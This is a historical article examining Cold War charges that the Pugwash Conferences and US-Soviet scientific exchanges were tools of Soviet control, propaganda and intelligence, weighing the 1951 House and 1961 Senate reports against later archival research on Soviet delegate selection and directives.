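# Cold War charges that scientist dialogues served Soviet propaganda and intelligence

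## What were the scientist dialogues, and why did they draw suspicion?

The Cold War scientist dialogues were meetings and exchange visits through which American and Soviet scientists kept in contact from the late 1950s. The best known are the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, private meetings on nuclear weapons and disarmament that began in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. The two countries also agreed to host each other's scientists and students under official exchange programs. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, describe the first conference as a rare channel between scientists of East and West, and the later ones as a forum for second-track diplomacy. Second-track, or Track II, diplomacy means policy talks between people who do not formally represent their governments; official talks are Track I.

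Both kinds of contact drew accusations in the United States. Senators, the FBI, diplomats and journalists charged that Moscow controlled the Soviet delegates and used the meetings for propaganda and intelligence gathering, and that the American participants did not realize it. Staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee set out the case against Pugwash at length in 1961, but most elements of that case predated Pugwash. Critics of talks between American and Chinese specialists on artificial intelligence now raise similar objections.

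### How Pugwash and the exchange programs began

Pugwash grew out of alarm over the hydrogen bomb. In March 1954 an American test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific spread fallout over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and people living in the Marshall Islands. That December the British philosopher Bertrand Russell warned of nuclear war on BBC radio, then drafted a statement for eminent scientists to sign. Albert Einstein signed it shortly before he died in April 1955. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which Russell read to the press in London on 9 July 1955, urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and called on scientists to hold a conference to assess the danger.

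The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had worked on the American atomic bomb, chaired that press conference and later ran Pugwash for many years. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) recalled that Russell wanted signatories from both the left and the right. Of the eleven who signed, only Leopold Infeld of Poland lived in a communist country. Another signatory, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a declared member of the Communist Party.

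Within days of the press conference, Cyrus Eaton, a railway and steel magnate from Cleveland, offered to pay for the scientists' conference if they held it at his lodge in Pugwash, where he was born. The organizers preferred India, whose prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, favoured the idea, and they planned a meeting there for the winter of 1956–57. Rotblat attributed its cancellation to the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, but Eric Burhop, a London physicist who did much of the organizing, told colleagues in a December 1956 letter that the reasons were mainly financial. The organizers then went back to Eaton.

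Carola Sachse traces Eaton's patronage in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse 2020), a volume on the early conferences. Eaton alone paid for the first two conferences, both in Canada, and his office staff typed and circulated the papers. For the third, in Austria in 1958, he gave $10,000 of the $24,000 that private donors contributed. He was a Western capitalist, but he praised the Soviet Union, counted its leader Nikita Khrushchev as a friend and talked freely to newspapers about "his" scientists. In 1960 the senior American members publicly broke with him.

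Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came to Pugwash in July 1957. Aleksandr Topchiev, chief scientific secretary of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the Soviet group, which included the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn. The organizers invited participants as individuals rather than representatives, and kept the press out of the sessions. Rotblat thought these rules let people speak more freely than delegates at official negotiations could, but the rules also kept outsiders from checking what anyone had said.

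A Continuing Committee ran Pugwash between conferences and decided whom to invite. Its first five members were Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell from Britain, Skobel'tsyn from the Soviet Union, and Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, from the United States. Before the committee first met, in London in December 1957, Rotblat and Rabinowitch asked British and American scientists what sort of meeting they wanted. Most wanted small meetings, either to clarify scientists' own thinking or to influence governments on immediate questions, and few favoured large gatherings that would address resolutions to the world. The committee chose small meetings and held few public events, although nearly 10,000 people heard speeches in Vienna after the third conference. By 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least once.

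The exchange programs differed in that governments negotiated them. On 27 January 1958 the State Department and the Soviet ambassador concluded an agreement on cultural, technical and educational exchanges. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President on the Agreement With the Soviet Union*, welcomed it the same day as a route to better understanding. In 1959 the US National Academy of Sciences and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to exchange scientists under the terms of the general agreement; the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) reprints the text. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the two governments signed a successor agreement for 1960–61 in Moscow on 21 November 1959. They kept renegotiating every two years, and participation rose and fell with political relations. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*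 puts the lag at about two years: relations began to thaw in 1969, but the number of American participants in 1971 was the second lowest on record and rose substantially only in 1973.

### The Soviet-backed peace campaigns

By the time the scientists met in Nova Scotia, many Americans already suspected that any gathering where Soviet citizens spoke about peace was Soviet propaganda. Their suspicion came from a series of congresses and petitions that Moscow had supported since the late 1940s.

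The series began with a congress of intellectuals in Wrocław, Poland, in August 1948. Geoffrey Roberts, a historian of Soviet foreign policy who worked through the Russian archives for his chapter in Kraft and Sachse, finds that the idea came from French and Polish communists, not Moscow. But the Soviet leadership quickly saw its potential and supplied political backing and money. A much larger congress followed in Paris in April 1949, with nearly 2,000 delegates. It condemned NATO, demanded a ban on nuclear weapons, and elected a permanent committee, with Joliot-Curie as chair of its executive bureau. In 1950 the committee launched the Stockholm Appeal, a petition for the same ban. More than half a billion people signed within a few months, many of them in China and the Soviet Union, but also seventeen million in Italy and fifteen million in France. A congress in Warsaw that November turned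 the movement into the World Peace Council, again headed by Joliot-Curie.

Its counterpart among scientists was the World Federation of Scientific Workers. Scientists' unions and associations from fourteen countries had founded the federation in London in July 1946. Joliot-Curie was also its president. The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a communist and a leading figure in both organizations, worked closely with him.

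Joliot-Curie's own statements made him easy to attack. In April 1950 he told a congress of the French Communist Party that communist scientists would never give "a scrap of their science" for war against the Soviet Union. The French government removed him as head of its atomic energy commission later that month.

The Soviet records that Roberts cites support much of what Western governments suspected about the World Peace Council. The Soviet Peace Committee passed substantial Soviet funding to it. The Communist Party gave its two main representatives, the writers Ilya Ehrenburg and Aleksandr Fadeev, written instructions before every leadership meeting. The movement also cut ties with the Yugoslav peace committee when Stalin broke with Yugoslavia. Roberts says that at its birth the movement was "a classic communist front organization", meaning a body that looks independent while a party or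 government secretly directs it.

He also finds that influence ran the other way, since the instructions often repeated what Ehrenburg and Fadeev had recommended after talking to Joliot-Curie and his colleagues. In January 1955 Joliot-Curie told the council's bureau that a nuclear war could destroy all human life. Soviet critics had just attacked the premier, Georgy Malenkov, for a similar statement, and Moscow sent urgent orders to make Joliot-Curie back down. He refused, and repeated the claim before a world assembly in Helsinki that summer. The council's membership was also widening, though it kept a large pro-Soviet core. Leaving aside members from communist states, a Soviet analysis of the council elected in Helsinki counted 84 communists, 79 sympathizers and "progressives", 23 socialists and their sympathizers, and 98 people from "bourgeois" parties.

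### The House report of 1951

American investigators had settled on their view of the campaign several years before it widened. The House Committee on Un-American Activities published its *Report on the Communist "Peace" Offensive* on 1 April 1951, while American troops were fighting in Korea. The report called the campaign "the most dangerous hoax ever devised" by international communism and said its purpose was to disarm and defeat the United States.

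In a chapter on scientists, the committee wrote that Communist strategists wanted them to give secret information to Soviet intelligence, sabotage American atomic weapons production, and influence governments and public opinion. It cited the atomic spies Klaus Fuchs and Alan Nunn May in Britain, Raymond Boyer in Canada and Harry Gold in the United States. It held that some specialists were "completely ignorant of the realities of political affairs", and that their belief in the free exchange of knowledge made them easy to exploit. Soviet scientists had no such freedom. Communist governments pressed them into writing letters to colleagues abroad, and any who passed information to foreigners would face prison or a firing squad. The committee named the World Federation of Scientific Workers as a front organization.

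The four were real spies, but the committee offered no evidence in that passage that any of them had come to espionage through a peace congress. Much of its case against individuals rested on association. In a section on the American chemist Linus Pauling, the committee listed the conferences he had sponsored and the statements he had signed, and concluded that he served organizations subservient to the Soviet Union. It conceded in a note at the front of the report that some of the people named had withdrawn their support when they learned of the communist connection, and that organizers might have used other names without permission.

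Several of the people in the 1951 report's chapter on scientists took part in the new venture four to six years later. Joliot-Curie, Pauling and Einstein signed the manifesto. Leo Szilard, a physicist whom the report mentioned because a peace-movement magazine had praised him, attended the first conference in Pugwash. An official in Washington who still had the report could look up their names in it.

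### What Pugwash inherited

He would have found a real connection. The Federation had wanted an international conference of scientists since 1951, when Infeld proposed one, and in September 1954 its executive declared the conference its most important task. Its Soviet branch promised to take part and offered Skobel'tsyn, an old friend of Joliot-Curie from Marie Curie's laboratory, for the organizing committee. In January 1955 Burhop, working with Joliot-Curie on the Federation's behalf, wrote to a hundred scientists to propose such a meeting.

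Joliot-Curie put the same idea to Russell, who disliked it. Russell told Einstein that a big conference would take too long to organize, run into visa trouble and end in disagreement, and that a statement signed by a few eminent people would do more. Then Burhop visited Russell at home, and the next draft, dated 5 April 1955, opened with the call for scientists to assemble. On this evidence, Roberts credits Joliot-Curie with inserting the call and argues that Pugwash might not have happened without him and the Federation. Moscow knew of the negotiations. That spring Joliot-Curie worried that Russell's changes were making the text pacifist and asked Ehrenburg whether he should break off. Ehrenburg passed the question to the party leadership, which wanted more details before answering.

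Rotblat instead credits Russell with starting the movement, adds that he and Rabinowitch had already worked out their own agenda by 1955, and leaves the Federation out of his account of the founding. Roberts relies in part on a memoir by Burhop, who later became the Federation's president, so both accounts rely partly on a participant with a reason to favour his own organization. Letters from the time support Roberts on the origin of the conference proposal and Rotblat on who shaped the meeting that finally took place.

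People and contacts passed from the Federation to Pugwash. Burhop handled much of the correspondence, and in May 1957 he telegraphed Moscow for the names of the Soviet delegates. The Federation could regard two of the first five members of the Continuing Committee as its own: Powell, who chaired the Federation's executive, and Skobel'tsyn.

Rotblat kept out almost everything else. He refused £500 that the Federation offered toward the Indian meeting because he believed Americans, especially Rabinowitch, would stay away if its name appeared. Pugwash collected no mass petitions and did not have to follow votes of the Federation's assembly. Russell, its most famous founder, had proposed in the late 1940s to threaten the Soviet Union with preventive war. Burhop went to Nova Scotia only as technical staff and left his name off the closing statement so that the British group would not look too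 left-wing.

Afterwards he complained that Rabinowitch's published history of the meeting never mentioned the Federation. He accepted that publicity beforehand would have driven the Americans away, but wondered how far the Federation should go in playing down its own part. The organizers did keep quiet about the Federation's embarrassing role in the conferences' origins, and a hostile reader could call this concealment. But if the Federation had secretly run the conferences, they would hardly have turned down its money, and its chief organizer would hardly have complained about the lack of credit.

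### The four charges

Critics of Pugwash and of the exchange programs made four accusations, all of which the 1951 report had anticipated in some form:

- Control: the Soviet government picked its delegates and instructed them on what to say.
- Propaganda: it used the meetings to promote its policies, through public statements, press coverage or the mere appearance of agreement with eminent Westerners.
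- Intelligence: it used conferences and exchange visits to collect information, or to assess and recruit people.
- Naivety: the Americans who took part did not understand that this was happening.

The charges overlap in practice, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A delegate who reads out an approved speech may learn nothing secret. An American may know that his Soviet colleague has instructions and want to talk to him for that reason, since the colleague probably also reports to the people who wrote them. Rotblat valued the senior Soviet participants partly because they had influence with decision-makers in Moscow.

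The larger accusation, that Pugwash was a front organization, needs different evidence. A front is an organization that a state secretly directs, deciding its line and usually paying for it. A state can also exploit an independent meeting by directing its own delegates and making what use it can of the result, but other people set the agenda, invite the participants, find the money and remain free to refuse its proposals. In 1957 Pugwash had an American funder and only one Soviet member on its committee of five, so it is unlikely to have been a front, though the Soviet government could still choose and brief every scientist it sent.

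## What did Senate investigators charge in 1961?

In May 1961 the staff of the US Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published *Pugwash Conferences*, a 139-page case against the conferences. The report drew 15 conclusions about the conferences' sponsors, the Soviet delegates and the Americans who met them. Senator Thomas Dodd, a Democrat from Connecticut, then repeated its charges on television and in the Senate.

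The subcommittee belonged to the Senate Judiciary Committee and took its full name from the Internal Security Act, a 1950 law that required communist organizations to register with the government. By 1960 it was investigating communism in the peace movement. On 21 June that year it ordered Linus Pauling, the chemist the House committee had attacked in 1951, to name the scientists he had asked to help circulate a petition against nuclear testing. Pauling refused. That October, The Harvard Crimson's *Men of Good Will* (1960) called the senators' treatment of him persecution and warned that an investigating committee could easily turn into "a vigilante squad".

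### Who wrote it, and when

The staff analysis was a committee print, a document that a committee publishes for its own use and that its members need not vote to approve. The government's monthly catalogue for July 1961 lists it as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Pugwash conferences* (1961), with no individual author.

Paul Rubinson's chapter on American Pugwash scientists in Kraft and Sachse differs from the documents on two details. It calls the work the Dodd report and describes Dodd as the subcommittee's chairman, and in one place it dates the report to 1960 instead of 1961. The chairman was James Eastland of Mississippi. The Federation of American Scientists, an association that atomic scientists founded after the Second World War, named him as chairman in its September 1961 newsletter, and a print by the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee (1967) still lists him in that post, with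 Dodd next. Dodd spoke for the report in public, which probably explains the confusion.

The print dates from 1961. The catalogue assigns it to the 87th Congress, which first met in January of that year. Rubinson's own notes cite a subcommittee press release and a *New York Times* story, both dated 28 May 1961.

### How the staff argued

The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's staff focused on the sixth Pugwash conference, which met in Moscow at the end of 1960. According to a library summary of the subcommittee's report, they reviewed the background of the conferences, identified the main participants and considered how the Moscow meeting might relate to Soviet appeals for disarmament.

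Rubinson writes that the staff's sources were just favourable articles about Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*, the American Communist Party's newspaper. He is hostile to Dodd, whose charges he calls smears, and this description may be too narrow. The staff also made claims about the party and military rank of Soviet participants, which probably required biographical information. But to the extent that they relied on the communist press, their evidence could show only that communists welcomed the conferences, not who controlled them, because Moscow had reason to welcome an independent meeting that suited its policy.

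The staff wrote that Western scientists had sometimes argued strongly but had not been able "to compete with their Communist counterparts." They said Soviet scientists came as captives of "an inflexible political dogma" and hoped to exploit the conference for "the ends of Soviet imperialism."

In this passage the staff claimed that the Soviet side was winning. In their conclusions they were often more cautious, writing that the Soviet delegation "sought" to exercise ideological leadership, impose a discipline on the Americans and put pressure on American policy. Evidence of Soviet intentions would support these conclusions but not the opening claim, since the delegation could have tried and failed.

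### The 15 conclusions

The Federation of American Scientists reprinted the conclusions in its newsletter. The table paraphrases them in their original order and classifies each one by charge and by the kind of claim the staff made.

| No. | What the staff concluded | Charge | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People with a record of supporting communist causes, including a leading French Communist, helped start the conferences. | None of the four (sponsors) | Fact, used as guilt by association |
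| 2 | Some sponsors had shown a sharp and lasting hostility to the United States. | None of the four (sponsors) | Opinion, used as guilt by association |
| 3 | The Soviet government approved the conferences, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which was under party discipline, chose the delegates. | Control | Checkable fact |
| 4 | The money of Cyrus Eaton, who sympathized with Soviet policies, made the conferences possible. | None of the four (sponsors) | Fact, used as guilt by association |
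| 5 | Soviet participants included senior party and military figures with far more political, diplomatic and military experience than the Americans. | Control and naivety | Part fact, part judgement |
| 6 | The Soviet delegation tried to impose an international discipline that would outrank American scientists' duty to their government, and there was strong pressure for unanimity. | Propaganda | Inference |
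| 7 | The Soviet delegation tried to exercise ideological leadership. | Propaganda | Inference |
| 8 | The conferences served a Soviet design to discredit American nuclear policy and win acceptance for Soviet policy. | Propaganda | Inference |
| 9 | The Soviet government gave honours to Eaton and to some American participants. | None of the four (honours) | Fact, used as guilt by association |
| 10 | Bertrand Russell and the Soviet delegation set a tone that tended to weaken American scientists' will to resist Soviet aggression. | Propaganda | Inference |
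| 11 | The Soviet delegation and others tried to use the meetings to press for changes in American nuclear policy. | Propaganda | Inference about motive |
| 12 | The full proceedings went to Khrushchev, but nobody published them in the United States. | None of the four (secrecy) | Checkable fact |
| 13 | The conferences opened doors to delegations from communist countries that the United States did not recognize. | Propaganda | Part fact, part inference |
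| 14 | The Soviet press and the American communist press were uniformly sympathetic. | Propaganda | Fact, used as guilt by association |
| 15 | American participants in general did not understand how communism operated in science, or how the Soviet Academy and its members related to party and government. | Naivety | Inference |

According to the newsletter, the staff indicated that the conclusion about discipline and unanimity might not apply to the December 1960 conference in Moscow, the one they had studied most closely. Moscow was also where a Soviet delegation should have found it easiest to enforce agreement.

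### The factual claims

The staff were right that the Soviet Academy chose the delegates and answered to the Communist Party. If anything, they understated the party's control, since Soviet archives show that its leadership had to approve delegations.

The investigators' claim about Eaton's money was accurate for the first two conferences but out of date by the sixth. The Federation of American Scientists had published an account of the finances in October 1960, seven months before the staff analysis appeared. For the 1959 conference in Baden, Austria, the Continuing Committee asked Eaton only for secretarial help with the papers, and for the Moscow conference it declined even that. But Rubinson found that in 1967 an official of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences asked Eaton for $10,000 toward the conference in Ronneby, Sweden.

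The staff described the secrecy arrangements correctly, but American officials did not have to rely on published proceedings. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, attended the second conference in 1958. He reported to the committee and to President Eisenhower as soon as he returned. After the Moscow conference, he reported to the State Department. The staff's conclusion also leaves open whether Western leaders received the proceedings that went to Khrushchev, which would matter too.

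The staff presented the privacy of the meetings as a reason to suspect the Soviet side. Eaton also disliked the privacy. In 1966 he complained to the American group that "militant anti-communists" had restricted publicity on the pretext that great scientists would not talk frankly if newspapers reported what they said.

Wiesner's career also complicates the claim that experienced Soviet officials faced Americans who came only as individual scientists. Some Americans did, but others, such as Wiesner and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty, had ties to the government through the advisory committee. By the time the staff analysis appeared, Wiesner was President Kennedy's science adviser. He had no instructions from Washington comparable to those of a Soviet delegation, but he had experience with politics and weapons policy.

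The conclusion about unrecognized countries referred to a real dispute. Sachse's *Patronage Impossible* describes a news agency report of 13 September 1960 in which Eaton said the next conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit physicists from communist China. A conference abroad could therefore include people whom Washington kept out, and the staff inferred a political purpose from this. Beijing or Moscow could plausibly have had that purpose, but a private conference could not confer diplomatic recognition.

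### The inferences

The conclusion about an "international discipline" above national duty is the hardest to connect with a particular event. The staff may have meant the Vienna Declaration of 1958, a statement on the social responsibilities of scientists that became Pugwash's basic creed. If so, they blamed the wrong delegation, since Rubinson traces the declaration to a list of eleven "items of common belief" drafted by Eugene Rabinowitch, the principal American organizer.

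Rabinowitch's role also weakens the claim that Russell and the Soviet delegation set the tone, because he helped organize the first few conferences and set their agendas. Much of the discussion at the early meetings was about a nuclear test ban, particularly the technical problem of inspecting and verifying one. Russell's interests had moved elsewhere by the time of the Moscow conference. In 1960 he formed the Committee of 100, which used civil disobedience against nuclear weapons, and Rabinowitch later remarked that Pugwash had long been "much too tame" for Russell.

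To show that the meetings weakened anyone's will to resist, the staff would have needed evidence that participants changed their minds about defending the United States because of what they heard there. A critic could cite Wiesner's reports as evidence that Soviet scientists had persuaded him to support a test ban. After the 1958 conference, he told the advisory committee and the president that a ban would not endanger American security. After Moscow, he told the State Department that the Soviet side was willing to work with Kennedy on one. In 1963, some senators claimed that the Soviet scientists had lied to him.

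A defender of Wiesner could answer that his advice rested on a technical judgement about American weapons, which other experts could check, and that a test ban might benefit both countries. The real disagreement was over arms control. Whether people saw Wiesner's support for a test ban as damage or as a success depended on whether they thought any ban would help Moscow or that it would make the United States safer.

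The same disagreement applies to the claim that participants tried to put pressure on American nuclear policy. Pugwash existed to reach policymakers, and the Americans who took part hoped to influence both Soviet and American policy. The staff singled out the pressure on Washington and treated it as evidence of a Soviet purpose.

The conclusion about naivety is better supported than the claim about the will to resist. Rabinowitch, who was born in Russia, often had to interpret for the Soviet scientists because no other American scientist at the conferences spoke Russian. He also believed that scientific training produced a detachment that "helps to avoid errors into which partisanship often leads" politicians. Soviet delegates who had to answer to their government could not risk much detachment, and an American who expected it of them would have misjudged the conversation.

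Still, the staff generalized too far. Of the 66 members of the US National Academy of Sciences who answered Rabinowitch in an early survey, 13 opposed the conferences, partly because they distrusted Soviet intentions. So he had heard the objection from colleagues he respected. American scientists also knew about the Soviet Academy's relationship with the party. In the same issue that carried the 15 conclusions, the Federation of American Scientists reported on a decree in which the party's Central Committee reorganized the Soviet Academy and told it what kinds of research to concentrate on.

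Wiesner wrote in 1987 that his good relations with Soviet scientists had been very important to his work for a test ban under Kennedy and had given him information he could not have obtained elsewhere. These conversations were useful largely because some of the Soviet scientists were close to their government. One well-connected participant's account cannot establish what Americans "in general" understood, but the staff offered no comparable evidence for the opposing view in their conclusions.

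### Guilt by association

Several conclusions only imply an accusation, by stating facts that were true or at least arguable. The leading French Communist was evidently Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who did help start the process that led to Pugwash. Eaton visited Moscow in 1955, entertained Khrushchev and the first deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, in 1959, and received the Lenin Peace Prize from the Soviet government in 1960.

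These facts were relevant, because an investigator should ask who proposed a conference and who paid for it, and a Soviet prize for its patron is good evidence that Moscow valued him. But the staff also had to connect what the sponsors believed to what the conferences did, and Eaton is a poor example of that connection. According to Sachse, when Eaton spoke to the press in September 1960 as though the conferences were his, the scientists reacted more strongly than the government did. The organizers publicly disowned him and had turned down his help for the Moscow conference, so he was not directing them.

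Evgenii Fedorov praised the Moscow conference in *Izvestiya*, the Soviet government's newspaper, and complained that the American press was portraying it as "some sly maneuver of the Soviet Government". His article supports the staff's observation that Soviet coverage was sympathetic. It also shows that the suspicion had already appeared in American newspapers before the staff published.

### Espionage

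The staff did not accuse anyone of spying in any of their 15 conclusions. They came closest when they mentioned Soviet military figures among the delegates, scientists' natural wish to exchange information, and the proceedings that went to Khrushchev, but in each case their stated concern was political influence. Ten years earlier, by contrast, the House committee had made atomic espionage the main subject of its chapter on scientists.

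The investigators were already familiar with Soviet espionage. In 1960, the Justice Department had sent the subcommittee *Expose of Soviet Espionage May 1960*, which the FBI had prepared for the subcommittee. If the FBI had also supplied a case of espionage at a Pugwash conference, the staff would have had good reason to feature it.

The FBI might still have kept an intelligence case to itself to protect an informant or an investigation, and the staff might have discussed intelligence in the body of the report without making it a conclusion. But the staff's 15 conclusions are not evidence for the intelligence charge, even though they strongly suggest that Americans should be on their guard.

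### Dodd's campaign and the replies

On 17 June 1961 Dodd denounced Pugwash on a television station in Cleveland, Eaton's home city. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 117528* (2014) summarizes a letter Eaton wrote the next day to Russell, Rotblat, Cecil Powell and the British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker. According to Eaton, Dodd again called all the Soviet scientists political tools of an international conspiracy and described the Americans who met them as "deceived and misled".

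Eaton was the target of the attack and may have made it sound harsher when he repeated it. If he reported it fairly, Dodd went beyond the staff, who had written that the Soviet scientists included disciplined party representatives but had not concluded that every Soviet scientist was a tool.

Eaton replied with photographs of Soviet scientists from that week's *Life* magazine, pointed out that some of them had attended Pugwash conferences, and expressed shock that the Senate could lend its authority to such an "inaccurate and false report". This did not answer Dodd's charge, because Dodd had not denied that the Soviet scientists were brilliant, and a brilliant physicist could still carry instructions.

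Later in 1961 the Senate considered printing more copies of "The Pugwash Conferences", as described in the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Printing additional copies of committee print entitled "The Pugwash Conferences"* (1961). On 8 August Dodd gave a speech in the Senate that filled three pages. Eaton quoted from it as proof of an "increasingly bitter campaign" in another letter to Russell, which appears in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 117535* (2010). In the sentence Eaton chose, however, Dodd asked only that Western participants "be armed with the basic facts" about communist efforts to shape such conferences, and took for granted that Westerners would keep attending. The timing may also have mattered, since Pugwash was to meet in the United States for the first time that year, at Stowe in Vermont.

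American Pugwash scientists did little to answer Dodd. They had already dealt with what they saw as their most embarrassing connection in 1960, when Rabinowitch, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass published a letter about Eaton in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Rubinson found little urgency among them about charges of communist sympathy in the 1960s. They spent much more time on the opposite accusation, that the US government and especially the CIA controlled their group. He suggests that Eaton's frequent complaints about anti-communists may have made them less inclined to take the danger seriously.

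The Federation of American Scientists printed all 15 conclusions without a rebuttal and told its readers where to buy the full text. The *New York Times* reported the staff analysis under the headline "Senate Staff Study Hits Science Talks Promoted by Eaton". Readers who knew nothing else about Pugwash would have learned first of its tie to Eaton, the connection that left it most open to attack and that the American organizers had tried to break eight months earlier.

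In August, the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Lyman Lemnitzer, testified in favour of a new government agency for disarmament. Scientists who discussed disarmament with foreigners were working on a problem that the administration also wanted to study. But the House and Senate versions of the bill to create the agency required the FBI to investigate the loyalty of every employee, consultant and contractor before the agency could pay them. The administration had wanted to leave such requirements to the agency's head.

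### The 1964 sequel

Three years later, the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee issued a second staff analysis, the 107-page *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), which assessed the movement as of October 1964. Between the two reports, in August 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the kind of agreement that Pugwash had long advocated.

The sequel widened the subject from the Moscow meeting to the whole series of conferences, and its emphasis may also have changed. The library summary of the 1961 analysis refers to a possible relationship between the Moscow conference and Soviet disarmament appeals, while the summary of the sequel refers to Soviet attempts to influence the conferences' own "efforts for world disarmament". If the wording follows the staff's argument, the staff now saw Pugwash as a movement with its own aims that Moscow was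 trying to steer. That would be a weaker charge than the 1961 claim that the conferences formed an "organic part" of a Soviet design. But a cataloguer's one-line summary is slight evidence that the staff had changed their minds, and the subcommittee still thought Soviet influence on the conferences worth another 107 pages.

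## How did the Soviet state choose, instruct and debrief its delegates?

The Senate staff had no access to Soviet files when they wrote in 1961. Historians have since read some of those files, which support most of the charge that the state controlled its delegates. Party leaders decided which scientists could go to Pugwash, delegations carried written instructions, and delegation heads reported to the authorities when they returned. But Soviet scientists also used this chain of command for their own purposes, and one of the proposals they sent to their superiors came from an American.

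In his chapter in Kraft and Sachse, the historian Fabian Lüscher reconstructs the process for 1955 to 1960 from the records of the Soviet Pugwash group and its members' personal papers.

### From invitation to delegation

Senior people at the Academy of Sciences usually proposed the delegates, and the party's Presidium approved them. This Presidium was the inner leadership of the Central Committee, known in other periods as the Politburo. The Academy's governing body, also called the Presidium, had a role in the selection too.

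Party leaders were checking scientists' replies to Russell before Pugwash existed. In April 1955 Russell sent a draft of his manifesto to Skobel'tsyn, the only Soviet scientist among the seventeen people he hoped would sign. Skobel'tsyn answered in June with a letter that the party Presidium had approved. He was cautiously favourable but asked for a meeting to edit the final text. Russell published the manifesto the next month without Soviet revisions or signatures.

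That August an association of parliamentarians who favoured world government held a private conference in London to discuss the manifesto. Ivan Bardin, a vice-president of the Academy, and Vasilii Kuznetsov, the deputy foreign minister, chose four delegates to represent Soviet science, and the party Presidium accepted them without objection.

Doubravka Olšáková, who writes about Eastern Europe in the same volume, found that Russell had invited the physicist Petr Kapitsa and the biologist Nikolai Nuzhdin to the 1957 conference in Nova Scotia. The party kept both at home and sent Skobel'tsyn, the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin and Aleksandr Topchiev instead. Its Presidium also approved a fourth man, Vladimir Pavlichenko, who went as Topchiev's translator and reported to the KGB. Pugwash invited people as individuals, but the Soviet government treated an invitation as a place it could fill with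 someone else. Kapitsa attended in 1960, when the conference met in Moscow and he did not have to leave the country.

Topchiev, a chemist, was a natural choice to lead. He had joined the party in 1932 and served as deputy minister for higher education from 1947 to 1949 before taking up his post at the Academy. He often acted as a go-between for the two Presidiums and reported on his foreign trips to the Central Committee or directly to Khrushchev.

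Topchiev was also careful. In October 1956 he met Russell and Cecil Powell in the Welsh village of Chirk to discuss the conference they were planning for India. Russell said the conference would not discuss disputed political questions, then asked Topchiev what he thought of the uprising in Hungary, which had begun two days earlier. Topchiev replied that he could hardly give an accurate account, because he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other. This story comes from Topchiev's own notes of the conversation, and he had good reason to show in them that he had given nothing away.

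### The Lac Beauport directives

The second conference met in spring 1958 at Lac Beauport, Quebec. Topchiev again led the Soviet group, whose other members were Skobel'tsyn, Kuzin, Pavlichenko and the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov. They had twelve pages of directives that covered almost every turn the discussion might take.

The Academy's Presidium formally issued the directives. Lüscher treats them as the party's instructions, which is reasonable because the party controlled the Academy. But the heading does not show who drafted them, and Topchiev, as chief scientific secretary, may have helped to write his own. Ilya Ehrenburg and Aleksandr Fadeev had similarly influenced their own instructions for the World Peace Council.

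The delegation's main task was to "mobilize scientists to fight for the ban of atomic and hydrogen weapons" and for an end to testing. The delegates were to begin with a statement on where the disarmament problem stood, then propose ways to reduce the danger of nuclear war. They would offer these proposals as their own, although the government had settled the position in advance.

The opening statement had to mention Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union had launched the previous October. The delegates were to say that satellites had begun a new era, and that mankind now had to choose "either peaceful coexistence and comprehensive cooperation, or devastating atomic and thermonuclear war". Sputnik had shown that Soviet rockets could in theory reach any point on earth, and Lüscher reads the passage as a veiled threat. A Western scientist could also accept the argument,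 since missiles did make a nuclear war harder to prevent or survive. But the threat exaggerated Soviet capability. Lüscher quotes the historian Vladislav Zubok's judgement that Soviet strategic capacity against the United States remained hypothetical for many years.

The instruction to demand an immediate end to testing suited the Soviet testing schedule. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, and in March 1958 it announced that it would stop testing unilaterally. The United States was about to begin a major series in the Pacific, so an immediate halt would have set back the American program more. The Soviet government also still rejected the on-site inspections that Washington considered essential. A delegate who called for a test ban that month could sincerely want one and still be serving his government's tactics.

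The directives set the delegates' position on a scientific question, the dangers of radiation. The delegates were to stress that fallout from weapons tests could increase cancer and leukemia and cause genetic damage. They also had to "proceed from the point" that supplies of fissionable material for peaceful uses did not threaten health or the environment, and that civilian nuclear installations were not dangerous. Yet an accident at a civilian plant could expose people to the same kind of radiation as a bomb test, and Soviet research on low doses was only beginning. The government wanted to use fear of radiation against American testing without discrediting its own nuclear power program.

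The authorities told scientists which conclusion to draw on a question that researchers had not settled. This is stronger evidence for the charge of state control than the political instructions are, because any delegate might defend his country's foreign policy. American scientists also worked under official pressure. The US Atomic Energy Commission played down the danger of fallout, but scientists could contradict it in public, and some did.

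Lüscher warns that the directives reveal more about the party's aims at Lac Beauport than about how much freedom the delegates had once they arrived. He quotes the directives at length but draws on the delegation's report of April 1958 for only one item, a suggestion by the American physicist Leo Szilard for private talks between American and Soviet scientists. His account does not show whether Topchiev covered all twelve pages of the directives or left some out.

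### What they told Moscow afterwards

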